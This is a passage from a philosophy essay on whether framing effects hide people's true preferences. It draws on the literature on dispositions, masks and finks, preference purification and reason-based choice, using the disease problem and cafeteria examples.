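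On the context-relative reading, Leila is disposed to choose the sure programme when she reads "saved" and the gamble when she reads "die", and both claims are true. But this reading is too permissive. As with the ever finer descriptions of Ana's lunches, no two answers could conflict, so nobody's preference could ever be hidden. The saver would have one preference for when the units match and another for when they don't.

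Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, object that even a very exact trigger can give the wrong answer about whether an object has a disposition. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, quotes one of their triggers, a fall on Earth from one metre, through a substance with a density of 1.2 kg/m³, onto a surface of a stated hardness. A sturdy concrete block with one weak spot might shatter in exactly that fall but in almost no other, and nobody would call it fragile. A crystal glass that would survive just that fall is still fragile.

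Kroll thinks a block with one weak spot has two dispositions, one to stay intact when struck and another to shatter when struck on that spot with a particular force. Choices can have weak spots too. Suppose someone chooses the sure programme under every wording except one, which happens to remind her of a lottery win. It would be odd to conclude that she prefers the gamble, even if the questionnaire in front of her uses that wording. The comparison works well when one wording is clearly the exception, but neither the "saved" wording nor the "die" wording is.

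Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that extra detail also doesn't help if the response is a matter of chance. Hájek imagines a glass with a 90% chance of breaking if struck. The glass is fragile, but it isn't true that it *would* break if struck, because it might survive. Similarly, someone who takes tea over coffee nine times out of ten in identical circumstances surely prefers tea, yet it isn't true that she would take it on the next occasion.

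### Counting cases

Manley and Wasserman propose that an object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases, rather than under one decisive condition. A C-case is a specific way for C to occur. A fragile glass would survive some falls, thanks to packing or sorcery, but it would break in enough of the others, while the concrete block would break in too few. On this account, one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more cases. Vetter argues that to accommodate chance, each case has to be a complete possible history, in which the glass either breaks or doesn't.

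Suppose we collect ten ways of presenting the two programmes to Leila, six in terms of survivors and four in terms of deaths. She would choose the sure programme in the six, or 60% of cases. If someone writes ten more versions about deaths, the figure falls to six in twenty, or 30%. If we instead weight the original ten by how often newspapers use each kind of description, and nine reports in ten describe deaths, it falls to 10%. The figure changes each time even though Leila does not. Counting all possible cases is harder still, because there are infinitely many and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most of the sets we would need to compare have the same infinite size.

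Vetter also complains that nobody has explained what a "suitable" proportion is suitable for. A fragile glass might break in 70% of falls. In an example she takes from Manley and Wasserman, Fred counts as disposed to become violent in the evening if he does so on about a third of evenings. If fragility is a disposition to break in any situation, including sitting in a cupboard, breaking in less than 1% of situations may be enough. For a preference between two options, more than half looks like the natural threshold. But with Fred's threshold, Leila's original 60% and 40% would make her disposed to choose each programme.

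Kroll gives the counterexample of his computer's processor. It is disposed to overheat when it runs many processes, which is why the computer has a heatsink and fans. Anyone clever enough to design such a processor would know about the disposition and cool it, so the processor overheats in only a tiny proportion of possible cases, but it still has the disposition.

The saver could be in the same position. Companies that charge high fees know that customers prefer low ones, so they have a reason to state the fees in awkward units. If they all do so, he will pick the more expensive fund in most of the cases he could meet, partly *because* people like him have a preference that would otherwise show. Manley and Wasserman suggest that some cases may need more weight than others. But then, as Kroll notes, it is hard to see how counting cases improves on appealing to normal conditions. And if "normal"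 just means the conditions in which the disposition would show, the analysis is trivial.

### Raising the chance in some context

Gebharter and Fischer (2019), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, replace the if-then sentence with a claim about causes and probabilities. For a single trigger, the core of their definition is an inequality:

P(y | do(x, c)) > P(y | do(c)), for some context c

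Here y is the manifestation, x is the trigger and c is a set of background conditions. The inequality means that, with the background fixed, producing the trigger makes the manifestation more likely. The "do" marks conditions that someone brings about rather than merely observes. If a shop puts a cheese at the front for customers who already like it, higher sales there don't show that the position made people buy it, but moving the cheese could.

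Gebharter and Fischer add that x and y must describe possible events involving the kind of thing in question, and that the causal links and probabilities must be those of the real world. If a trigger has several parts, leaving out any of them must lower the probability. The definition applies to types of thing, such as things made of porcelain, not directly to a single cup. To apply it to Leila, we would have to consider her over many similar occasions, or consider people who resemble her.

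Their example is a sugar cube in shrink-wrap. With the wrapping on, putting the cube in water doesn't change the chance that it dissolves. If we remove the wrapping and keep everything else the same, putting it in water makes dissolving much more likely. One context where water has this effect is enough to make the cube soluble, so it is soluble even when wrapped. "If someone put it in water, it would dissolve" is false of the wrapped cube and true of the unwrapped one, but the cube's solubility doesn't change.

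The packed glass is fragile for the same reason. A concrete block isn't fragile when dropped, even if someone hits it with a sledgehammer just as it lands, because dropping it made no difference to whether it broke. Striking a styrofoam dish does make it more likely to break when the Hater is nearby and free to react, so Gebharter and Fischer reach the more surprising conclusion that the dish is fragile and the Hater enables the disposition to show itself. They also conclude that Martin's dead wire was conductive all along, and that finks are a kind of mask. By the same reasoning, the diner was disposed to choose the Rioja, and the tourist the modern museum, before either had to choose.

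Turyn objects that treating finks as masks makes it harder to predict what will happen next time. The teenager no longer wants to swim, so asking him again won't help, but the saver would pick the cheaper fund tomorrow if he saw a better brochure. Turyn also objects that Gebharter and Fischer describe masks as cancelling the trigger's influence, when many only weaken it. Bubble wrap that reduces a glass's chance of breaking in a fall from 50% to 20% still masks its fragility. Framing effects look more like this weaker kind of mask, since a change of wording usually shifts the percentage of people who choose each option without changing everyone's choice.

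### Why the trigger cannot be an offer

To apply this definition to preference, we have to choose a trigger. The obvious one, offering the option, is too weak, because nobody can choose what isn't on offer, and so offering an option can raise the chance that someone chooses it whether or not they prefer it. Suppose that A is available half the time, and that whenever it is, Leila tosses a coin to decide between A and B. The probability that she chooses A is 0.5 if we make it available and 0.25 if we leave its availability to chance. She therefore counts as disposed to choose A, although she has no leaning towards it. She would still count as disposed to choose A if she took B nineteen times out of twenty, since 0.05 is more than 0.025. By this standard everyone is disposed to choose anything they have some chance of choosing.

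The offer therefore has to stay constant, and the trigger has to be a difference in the options' content. Suppose two programmes, labelled 1 and 2, are always on offer, and chance settles which is the sure one and which is the gamble. The trigger is that programme 1 is the sure one, and the response is choosing programme 1. Someone who tosses a coin chooses programme 1 with probability 0.5 whether or not we make it the sure one, so she no longer counts as having the disposition. The same is true of someone who always picks whichever programme comes first.

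Someone who takes the sure programme 80% of the time, wherever it appears, has a 0.8 probability of choosing programme 1 when it is the sure one. If the labels are assigned at random, that probability is 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. The difference comes from her response to the content, which a test would have to detect.

Even this trigger doesn't exclude every mimic. The waiter would recommend the Rioja wherever it appeared on the wine list, so the diner's orders would follow the content too. We could exclude the waiter by ignoring contexts in which he is free to steer the diner, but the definition allows any context, so we have no grounds for doing that.

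### Disposed both ways

That permissiveness has an awkward result for Leila. Suppose she takes the sure programme with probability 0.8 under "saved" and 0.3 under "die". Making programme 1 the sure one raises the chance that she picks it from 0.5 to 0.8 when the context is "saved", and making it the gamble raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.7 when the context is "die". She therefore counts as disposed to choose the sure programme over the gamble and, at the same time, the gamble over the sure programme, whichever questionnaire is in front of her.

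Gebharter and Fischer accept that a physical object can have two seemingly opposed dispositions at once. A bouncy ball bounces when warm and breaks when deep frozen, and they hold that it is both elastic and fragile at any temperature. Lewis also allows that a glass can be disposed both to break and not to break when struck, if it has one property that would make it break and another that would remove the first before the glass could break. These dispositions don't contradict each other, because each concerns what would happen under its own conditions.

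But a preference favours one option over the other. If preferring A to B only meant being disposed to choose A over B in some context, Leila would prefer each programme to the other. The same would be true of nearly everyone and nearly any pair of options, because a strange enough context could lead a person to choose either one.

Turyn's account of masks leads to the same symmetry. Leila is less likely to choose the sure programme under "die" than under "saved", so "die" masks her disposition to choose it. By the same comparison, "saved" masks her disposition to choose the gamble. We can take the bubble wrap off a glass to see what happens without it, but we can't present the disease problem without any wording to see what Leila would choose.

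Finding a wording under which Leila picks the sure programme doesn't show that she preferred it all along, since under another wording she picks the gamble. To show that a preference was hidden, we need a reason to think that one of the wordings kept it from showing, and the reason can't just be that we like the other answer better. We have such a reason for the saver, because he was looking for the lower fee from the start and would change his choice as soon as somebody converted the figures for him.

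## Whether a person's own psychology can hide a preference

Packing lies outside the glass it protects, but a frame has to work through the person who reads it. The saver's brochures misled him only because he didn't convert the fees in his head. The word "die" can change Leila's choice only by changing what she attends to, remembers or feels. This suggests an argument against hidden preferences in general:

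1. A mask or fink has to lie outside the thing that has the disposition.
2. A frame changes a choice by acting through the chooser's own attention, memory or emotion.
3. So whatever keeps her from choosing A under that frame lies inside her.
4. So under that frame she is not disposed to choose A, and the frame has not hidden a preference for A. Either it removed the preference or she never had one.

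If the argument works, very few preferences are hidden. A jammed voting machine could still hide one, or someone pushing a woman's hand towards the tea. But every framing effect would show either that people lacked a preference or that their preferences varied with the context. Even the 73% who chose the worse pair of bets would not have been disposed to choose the better pair while looking at the questionnaire.

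### Why an internal blocker might remove the disposition

The philosopher Sungho Choi defends the first premise. In an example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a glass with the same microstructure as an ordinary fragile one, plus an internal property that would change this microstructure if anything struck the glass. Choi says that this glass is not fragile. He contrasts it with a triangle whose internal property would turn it into a rectangle if anyone started counting its corners. It is clearly still a triangle. Choi concludes that an object can have a shape despite an internal fink, but cannot have a disposition despite one.

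Handfield and Bird (2007) extend this to masks in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. Joon's body doesn't produce lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the lactose in milk, so he mixes some into his milky drinks to avoid discomfort. He is still lactose intolerant, but the added lactase masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase. Nobody would say that Jim is also lactose intolerant but has a natural mask. They conclude that an object with an internal blocker doesn't have the disposition.

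Whether a disposition is present can depend on which object we are talking about. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, even if a separate fail-safe device would drop boron rods into it in time to prevent this. The uranium, rods and device taken together include the safeguard, so the combination is not disposed to melt down, provided the device works.

Someone could use this to defend hidden preferences by saying that the preference belongs to the part of the mind that evaluates outcomes. Attention and emotion would be outside that part, so they could mask the preference. Handfield and Bird consider a similar argument in a debate about what it takes to follow the rule for addition. In one example, Saul, who can add, forgets to carry and says that 189 plus 277 is 456. If knowing how to add is a disposition to give correct sums, Saul must have been disposed to say 466, and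 his own poor memory must have interfered. Perhaps one component of his brain adds correctly, just as the processor in a pocket calculator could add longer numbers if the calculator had a bigger display and more memory.

They reply that this needs a reason for choosing the processor rather than the processor plus the memory, though they allow that neuropsychology might one day supply one. They also point out that Saul, not a component of him, answers the question. Both points apply to preferences. If someone says that Leila's true preference lies in the part of her that counts lives, and that her dread at the word "die" is interference, they have to explain why the dread isn't part of what she prefers.

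Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. If dispositions can survive internal blockers, Saul is disposed to answer 466 and also disposed to answer 456, and we need a principle to decide which disposition is his grasp of addition. The same problem arises for Leila, who is disposed to choose each programme over the other.

### The case for internal masks and finks

Randolph Clarke thinks something within a person can keep an ability or disposition from showing. He imagines a strong man with an internal property that saps his strength whenever he touches a heavy object, and holds that the man is strong until he touches one. Clarke also recalls a game of American football he played when he was eight or nine. He broke free of the defenders and ran for the goal, but dropped the ball. He says he was able to score, but his disposition to drop the ball when running masked that ability.

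Choi replies that if internal masks are possible, then aluminium is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky, which Choi finds absurd. Aluminium has the sort of microstructure that makes metals rust, and only the layer of oxide it forms on itself protects it. Similarly, a bird is heavy enough to fall, but keeps itself in the air by flying.

Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, tries to explain why the football case seems acceptable and the bird case doesn't. One factor is the circumstances, since there is nothing absurd about a bird being disposed to fall in a vacuum. The other is how often something has to happen for the disposition to count as present. If a bird has to fly in 90% of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can fall in at most 10% of them. But a boy might count as disposed to score if he succeeds in 30% of his runs, and as disposed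 to drop the ball if he drops it in 20%, so he can meet both standards.

Kittle doesn't discuss preferences, but if preferring A to B requires choosing A in more than half of cases, nobody can prefer A to B and B to A over the same cases. A person can still have an urge towards each if an urge only has to lead to the matching choice some of the time.

Another proposal is that only lasting blockers remove a disposition. The philosopher Michael Fara imagines someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons unless he drinks milk beforehand. Fara says the milk temporarily masks the disposition, but an operation to improve the man's digestion would remove it. Handfield and Bird aren't sure that undigested milk is part of the man, but they are willing to accept the distinction. It means that Saul can keep his disposition to add while he is drunk, but not if a permanently poor memory would always defeat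 him. Choi objects that a brick that regularly changes from rectangular to spherical and back is not disposed to roll while it is rectangular, even though that shape is temporary.

Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts external masks and finks, and thinks that standard dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic, should also accept internal masks and finks. One of her examples is a sour fruit containing Miraculin, a protein that makes sour things taste sweet. Someone who rejects internal masks has to say that this fruit isn't sour. Now suppose a bystander has a spray that would stop the protein from affecting the eater's tongue. The fruit would then taste sour. If that makes it sour, two identical fruits can differ in sourness because of who is standing nearby, so sourness isn't intrinsic. This undermines the case against internal masks, because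 that case relies on dispositions being intrinsic to explain why an external blocker doesn't remove them.

It seems strained to say that the fruit near the spray only mimics sourness, because the taste would come from the fruit's own acid. Similarly, a shy diner might want to send back a cold soup but never dare to unless a confident friend is at the table. If her shyness removes the preference to send it back, then she has that preference only when the friend is there, even if her tastes and her shyness are the same when the friend is away.

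Choi has a practical objection to accepting internal masks. Suppose scientists discovered that every grain of rice contained a lethal compound together with its antidote, mixed so that nobody could normally separate them. Calling rice poisonous would be unhelpful, since we use the word to find out what is safe to eat. Ashwell's term "superficial dispositions" suggests the reply that everyday talk is often about dispositions that nothing inside the object would stop from showing. The superficial disposition is enough to predict what the diner will do when she eats alone, but a restaurant deciding whether to ask its customers about the soup needs to know about the disposition that something inside her stops from showing.

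### What is inside the chooser and what is on the page

Even if Choi is right about glasses, the argument about frames fails as it stands. His test for unclear cases is whether an exact internal duplicate of the object, under the same laws of nature, could clearly have the disposition. The self-protecting glass fails this test because every duplicate has the same protection. The saver passes because a duplicate of him, just as unlikely to convert percentages, would pick the cheaper fund if the brochures used the same units. His habit makes him vulnerable to brochures that use different units, but those brochures are outside him.

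The test doesn't settle Leila's case. Before she reads anything, a duplicate of her given the "saved" version would choose the sure programme, and one given the "die" version would choose the gamble, so both dispositions pass the test. The result also depends on when we apply the test. Once she has read the word "die" and felt dread, any duplicate of her at that moment feels the same dread. The argument is therefore strongest where a frame has already changed someone's state of mind, and whether the person's preference survives then depends on the kind of state.

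### Wanting coffee and wanting to sleep

Sometimes another desire keeps a preference from showing. In her doctoral thesis, *Desires and dispositions*, Ashwell (2009) gives the example of wanting coffee because she loves the taste, but also wanting to refrain so that she can sleep. She argues that someone with conflicting desires has conflicting dispositions to behave. She starts from objects in general, which she thinks can have conflicting dispositions even if they don't have minds.

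*Conflicts of desire*, a later paper by Ashwell, contrasts this view with standard functionalism, on which a person's mental states together determine how she is disposed to behave. On that picture, someone whose wish to sleep outweighs her love of coffee has a single disposition, to refuse the cup. Ashwell thinks this misses the ordinary experience of being torn, in which desires push in different directions and one may overpower the other. On her view, the woman who refuses is still disposed to drink. If a friend tells her that the coffee is decaffeinated, she will reach for it, and we don't have to suppose that she has just acquired a liking for the taste. (A functionalist could explain this too, since the news changes one of her beliefs, so the example fits Ashwell's view without proving it.)

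This account is harder to extend to preferences. If a preference is a total evaluation, as Hausman (2023) maintains in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, it already takes into account both the coffee's taste and its effect on sleep. A woman can want to drink the coffee and also want to leave it. But if she says "all things considered, I prefer drinking it to leaving it, and leaving it to drinking it", she either hasn't made up her mind or is contradicting herself, rather than describing two forces in conflict.

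Ashwell's account therefore supports hidden desires more directly than hidden preferences. Leila may want to make sure that some people survive, and she may also be horrified at accepting 400 certain deaths. She can have both attitudes under either wording, but "saved" strengthens the first and "die" strengthens the second. The weaker desire is still present but doesn't show in her choice. This doesn't establish that she had a preference between the programmes that one of the wordings hid.

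### Reasons that change with the frame

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues, by contrast, that such conflicts can be rational, because each description of the outcome brings out considerations that really matter. In his example, Agamemnon's fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people. He also prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following Artemis's will *is* murdering his daughter. Bermúdez calls these preferences quasi-cyclical, because Agamemnon ranks the same outcome both above and below another, depending on how it is described.

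Guala (2022), in *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations*, replies that Bermúdez has confused preferences with reasons, desires, emotions and responses. Guala says that to form a preference rationally, a person has to identify the reasons and weigh them coherently. On this view, Agamemnon has a reason to obey the goddess and a reason to spare his daughter, and each may come with a strong emotion, but he doesn't yet have two rational preferences.

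An emotion can produce a preference without being one, so this is consistent with Guala's earlier example of Tony, whose preference against pepperoni once worked through disgust alone. Tony's disgust led to the same refusal as his memory and habit did, whereas Agamemnon's emotions pull him towards opposite choices.

Guala's distinction seems right for cases like the coffee, where it would be odd to count each desire as a preference. It is less decisive against Bermúdez. Guala describes how people form preferences rationally, and someone who has weighed nothing might still have an irrational preference. Bermúdez could also say that Agamemnon has weighed his reasons carefully and still reaches a different verdict under each description. In that case, Agamemnon may have no overall preference to discover.

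### A passing state, a lasting trait and an open conflict

These arguments suggest asking how long the internal state lasts, whether it depends on how the choice is presented, and whether the person had ever settled the question it affects.

For years, Mara has preferred flying to her sister's house to driving for nine hours. One evening she watches a film about a plane crash, and when her sister calls, she says she'll drive. By the weekend the fear has faded and she wants to fly again, although she has learned nothing new about planes. It is reasonable to say that a passing state blocked a standing preference. Her choices before and after the film support this, and so does her return to the old choice without having to reconsider anything. A passing mood doesn't always block a preference, though. Someone who chooses comedies when he is sad may enjoy them more then, in which case his sadness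 helps explain what he prefers.

Osman, by contrast, has always been cautious. He takes the sure option over the gamble whether a question mentions gains or losses, and he doesn't regret it afterwards. His caution is part of his preference, so it doesn't hide a preference for gambling, even if he would gamble without it. Similarly, aluminium isn't prone to rust just because it would rust without the oxide layer it forms. The saver's failure to convert percentages may last as long as Osman's caution, but it isn't part of what he wants from a fund, and a clearer brochure makes it irrelevant.

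Ines has to decide whether her father should move in with her or into a care home. When her brother reminds her of a promise she made to their father, she says he should live with her. When her husband asks how the children would cope, she says the care home. She cares about the promise and the children in both conversations, but she has never weighed one against the other. If she later does so and decides on the care home, she will have formed a preference, not uncovered one that her brother's reminder had hidden.

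## Choosing the conditions that count as revealing a preference

Reference conditions are the conditions in which an analyst counts a choice as showing the preference. Anyone who says that Mara preferred flying all along is treating her ordinary evenings as reference conditions and the evening of the film as an exception. Few people would dispute those conditions, because her fear soon passed. Reference conditions are harder to choose for Leila, whose answer changes with the wording. Saying that "die" masks her preference means treating "saved", or some third presentation, as a reference condition.

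### Why nobody can unwrap an option

Nobody can remove the wording from the two programmes Leila is offered the way they can remove the wrapping from a glass. Order and mood raise the same problem, since she has to read about one programme first and be in some mood when she does.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. For the same delivery time, they picked more unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, when choosing in the late afternoon than just after lunch. They were probably hungrier in the afternoon, and today's hunger seems irrelevant to what someone should eat next week. But choosing on a full stomach isn't neutral either, because a full worker may forget how good the Mars bar will taste, just as a hungry one may think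 about it too much.

Prices have the same problem. In another experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, some students received a coffee mug and said what they would sell it for, while others said how much money they would take instead of a mug. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Being told that you own a mug is a poor reason to double its value, but that doesn't establish whether the sellers' price was too high or the choosers' price too low.

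The reference condition could be one in which the person gives every attribute equal attention, but Sugden (2015), in *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, replies that what counts as equal depends on how we divide up the attributes. Suppose someone is choosing a snack for its taste and its effects on her body. Taste gets half of her attention if we treat those effects as one attribute, but a third if we treat health and slimness as two.

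Sugden also examines a model by the economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in which people give extra weight to whichever attribute stands out. Suppose a customer rates an Austrian wine 6 out of 10 and a French wine 9. In a shop, the Austrian wine costs $10 and the French wine $20. The French wine is 1.5 times as good but costs twice as much, so price stands out and she may buy the Austrian one. A restaurant adds $30 to both prices. The French wine then costs 1.25 times as much, so quality stands out and she may buy the French one instead.

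The economists treat the shopper's choices as distortions of a "rational" preference that gives each attribute a fixed weight. They suggest discovering this preference by asking what she would pay for one bottle on its own, when she has no expectations about prices. But Sugden points out that people find it very hard to price something in isolation, so they look for comparisons. If a researcher first asks whether they would pay a particular sum, their final answers move towards that sum. Pricing a bottle on its own is therefore another context, and the economists need a reason to prefer it to the others.

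### Taking out the mistakes

Another approach is to imagine a chooser who makes no mistakes instead of looking for a neutral presentation. In *Nudge*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The preference someone would reveal under these conditions is her latent preference. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to reconstruct it "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman.

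They accept that this can be reasonable when there is an objective ranking to compare the choices with. Some energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less for the same energy, just as the saver wanted the lower fee. But there is no similar objective ranking of an apple and a Mars bar.

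For such cases, Infante and colleagues argue that purification relies, figuratively, on an "inner rational agent". If removing a person's errors would stop her choices from depending on context, she must already be able to reason her way to a ranking that is independent of context. Economists who assume this don't say what the reasoning is. They treat ordinary psychology, such as attention and hunger, as a faulty shell around someone who would otherwise choose consistently. Infante and colleagues object that the psychology that explains people's choices provides no evidence of this ability.

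One could try to identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking probably evolved later and may mainly help automatic thinking when it has difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect slow thinking to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

Their best example uses Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria, where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Joe takes the cake if it is at the front and the fruit if that is at the front. An imaginary customer called SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that doesn't settle how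 much enjoyment is worth how much health. If his reasons leave the matter open, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without breaking any rule of sound reasoning, so the display can still affect the choice after all of Joe's errors have been corrected.

If a rational person must rank every pair of options, as a critic could insist, SuperReasoner would have to make up any preference Joe lacks, perhaps arbitrarily, and we would have little reason to attribute that preference to Joe. As with the electro-fink, the change we make to Joe may create the preference it is supposed to reveal.

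The example shows that a choice can depend on context without involving a mistake, so we can't infer an error, or a hidden preference, from the dependence alone. Corrected conditions can still be useful. If Joe avoids the fruit only because he wrongly believes it contains nuts, telling him the truth is an excellent way to find out what he prefers.

Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a latent preference without assuming an inner agent. In his version, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets, which would make fruit his latent preference.

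In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer with a fuller version of the story, in which Joe also values small pleasures and thinks that people can stick too rigidly to their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror, but if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. If we asked Joe whether he is more truly himself at the mirror or at the counter, his answer might depend on where he was at the time.

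This seems right if Joe sometimes regrets the cake and sometimes regrets the fruit, but whether he does is a question of fact. Hausman's inference would be much stronger if Joe regretted the cake wherever he was and never regretted the fruit.

Hausman later moved closer to his critics. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022), he accepts that Thaler and Sunstein's position commits them to an inner rational agent. He also thinks many nudges, which steer people without restricting their options, influence how preferences form. When a firm enrols its employees in a pension plan unless they opt out, many who had no fixed preference about such plans stay in. Hausman finds it more plausible that the default helped them form a preference than that it revealed a hidden one.

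For the disease problem, corrected conditions would at least include giving Leila both wordings and checking that she understands they describe the same programmes. If she then chose the sure programme whichever wording came first, that would be some evidence that "die" had hidden a preference for it, though she might instead have formed the preference while comparing the two wordings. If her choice still depended on which wording came first, it would be hard to identify any remaining mistake to correct.

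### A fixed ranking and a changing view

Instead of looking for one set of reference conditions, we could accept each context as a condition in which a preference shows. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, offer a model that makes this more informative than a list of what someone chooses where. They suggest that people see options as bundles of properties, and that only some of these properties are motivationally salient, meaning that the person cares about them in that context. In symbols:

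x<sub>K</sub> = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

Here P(x, K) is the set of all relevant properties that option x has in context K, and M(K) is the set of properties that are salient in K. Their overlap, x<sub>K</sub>, is the option as the person sees it. She ranks sets of properties the same way in every context and chooses the option whose x<sub>K</sub> ranks highest.

Dietrich and List's example is William, a dinner guest who is offering himself some fruit from a basket. It holds two small apples and one big banana. Taking a fruit is polite if it isn't the last of its kind. William ranks any polite choice above any impolite one, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit, so part of his ranking is:

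{small, polite} > {big} > {small}

At first, both size and politeness are salient to William. He sees each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}, so he takes an apple. Now suppose the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, and the smell makes William forget his manners. Politeness is no longer salient, so he sees the apples and the pear as {small} and the banana as {big}, and he takes the banana. His choice between the apple and the banana has flipped, although he still ranks {small, polite} above {big} and {big} above {small}.

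Another guest, Pauline, has the same ranking, but politeness is always salient for her. She may also take an apple from one basket and a banana from another, if the second basket has more bananas. Her choices change with the context because she cares whether she is taking the last fruit, whereas William's change because the context affects what he cares about. Both could count as having context-relative preferences, but only William has a reason to be embarrassed when he remembers his manners. Dietrich and List suggest that framing effects usually resemble the change in William.

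We can apply the model to Leila using two properties, S ("saves some people for certain") and D ("leaves some people to die for certain"). The sure programme has both properties and the gamble has neither. Suppose she ranks {S} above the empty set { }, and { } above {D}. If the word "saved" makes only S salient, she compares {S} with { } and takes the sure programme. If the word "die" makes only D salient, she compares {D} with { } and takes the gamble.

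On this reading, neither wording hides Leila's preference. Dietrich and List note that we can describe such choices in two ways. Either she has one stable preference between the options as she sees them, or her preference between the programmes themselves changes with the wording. Both descriptions imply the same choices, so we couldn't tell them apart by observing more of her choices.

If both properties were salient, the model would have Leila compare {S, D} with { }. The ranking so far doesn't settle that comparison, and the model doesn't require her to rank every pair of sets. If she does rank these two, calling the result her true preference between the programmes would again make one context, in which she sees both properties, the reference condition for the others.

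Like the ever finer descriptions of Ana's lunches, this model could fit any set of answers if we allowed properties such as "being the sure programme on the questionnaire that uses the word *saved*". Dietrich and List therefore want researchers to specify in advance which properties might plausibly matter. They also let salience differ between two contexts only if the contexts differ in some specified way, such as whether there is a smell of chocolate. Unlike making the trigger more specific, this version can turn out to be wrong. It predicts, for example, that a third wording that made only S salient should also lead Leila to the sure programme.

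### Principles that cannot all hold

Leila may also change her answer because she accepts principles that conflict. Gold and List model a decision as a series of propositions that a person considers one at a time, ending with a target proposition such as "the sure programme is better than the gamble". Leila has an initial disposition on a proposition if she would make a judgement about it when considering it alone.

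She considers the propositions one at a time and accepts each one she is disposed to accept, unless those she has already accepted settle the question. If they do, she follows the implication, even against her initial disposition. Gold and List prove that the order in which she considers the propositions can change her verdict on the target if and only if her initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent, meaning that some of the propositions she is disposed to accept imply the target and others imply its negation. She may never notice the conflict, because she need not be disposed to accept both a proposition and its negation.

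This inconsistency produces a framing effect only if the two presentations lead her to consider the propositions in orders that result in different verdicts. Whether they do is an empirical question. Someone with conflicting principles who always starts from the same one will give the same answer every time.

Gold and List work this out for the disease problem. Suppose that Leila is disposed to accept two principles:

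1. It is not worth risking that nobody will be saved when another programme would save some people for certain.
2. It is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death when another programme might save everyone.

If the word "saved" makes her consider the survivors first, she notes that the sure programme will certainly save some people, while the gamble might save nobody. She then accepts the first principle and concludes that the sure programme is better. If "die" makes her consider the deaths first, she notes that some people will certainly die under the sure programme, but possibly nobody will under the gamble, so she accepts the second principle and concludes that the gamble is better.

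Thinking for longer doesn't help her in this model. Suppose that she begins with the survivors, prefers the sure programme, and then considers the deaths. She accepts the facts about them but rejects the second principle, because it now contradicts her conclusion. If she had begun with the deaths, she would have rejected the first principle instead. She can consider every proposition and still reach a verdict that depends on where she started. Gold and List mention that a person could instead go back and revise what she accepted earlier, but she would still need some way to decide which principle to give up.

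In this version, Leila has no initial disposition to rank the programmes, so neither wording hides a preference between them. But she isn't making up her answer from nothing, because she already held both principles. Ines was in a similar position over her father's care.

Gold and List also consider someone who is already disposed to accept that the sure programme is better, perhaps because she has met the problem before. If she still holds both principles, the word "die" can lead her to judge the opposite. This looks more like a hidden preference, since she would have judged the sure programme better if she had considered only that question. But someone has to choose that condition too. It is no more obviously authoritative than pricing a bottle of wine on its own, and a judgement that leaves out all her reasons may be a poor guide to what she prefers.

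### When the choice is a value judgement

Researchers can find out what Leila chooses under each wording, what she chooses when she reads both, and whether their order matters. They can also study which properties she notices and which principles she accepts. None of these findings settles which answer should count when her answers conflict.

Sometimes we can use the person's own aims to choose which condition counts. Hausman mentions Gertrude in *Hamlet*, who drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. She wanted wine and didn't want to poison herself, so we can choose the condition in which she knows about the poison without deciding for her how much wine is worth.

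Hausman contrasts her with his friend Mary, a borderline diabetic who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. Mary knew what was in the mousse. To say that her regret reveals her preference and her choice at dinner obscures it, we would have to decide that her health should count for more than it did at the table. Hausman thinks that policymakers should stop claiming to know Mary's true preferences and rely openly on generalisations about what is good for most people, such as that fruit is healthier than mousse. This could justify a cafeteria in putting the fruit at the front, without the claim that customers preferred it all along.

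People can also choose reference conditions for themselves. The statistician Leonard Savage considered a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. He preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice.

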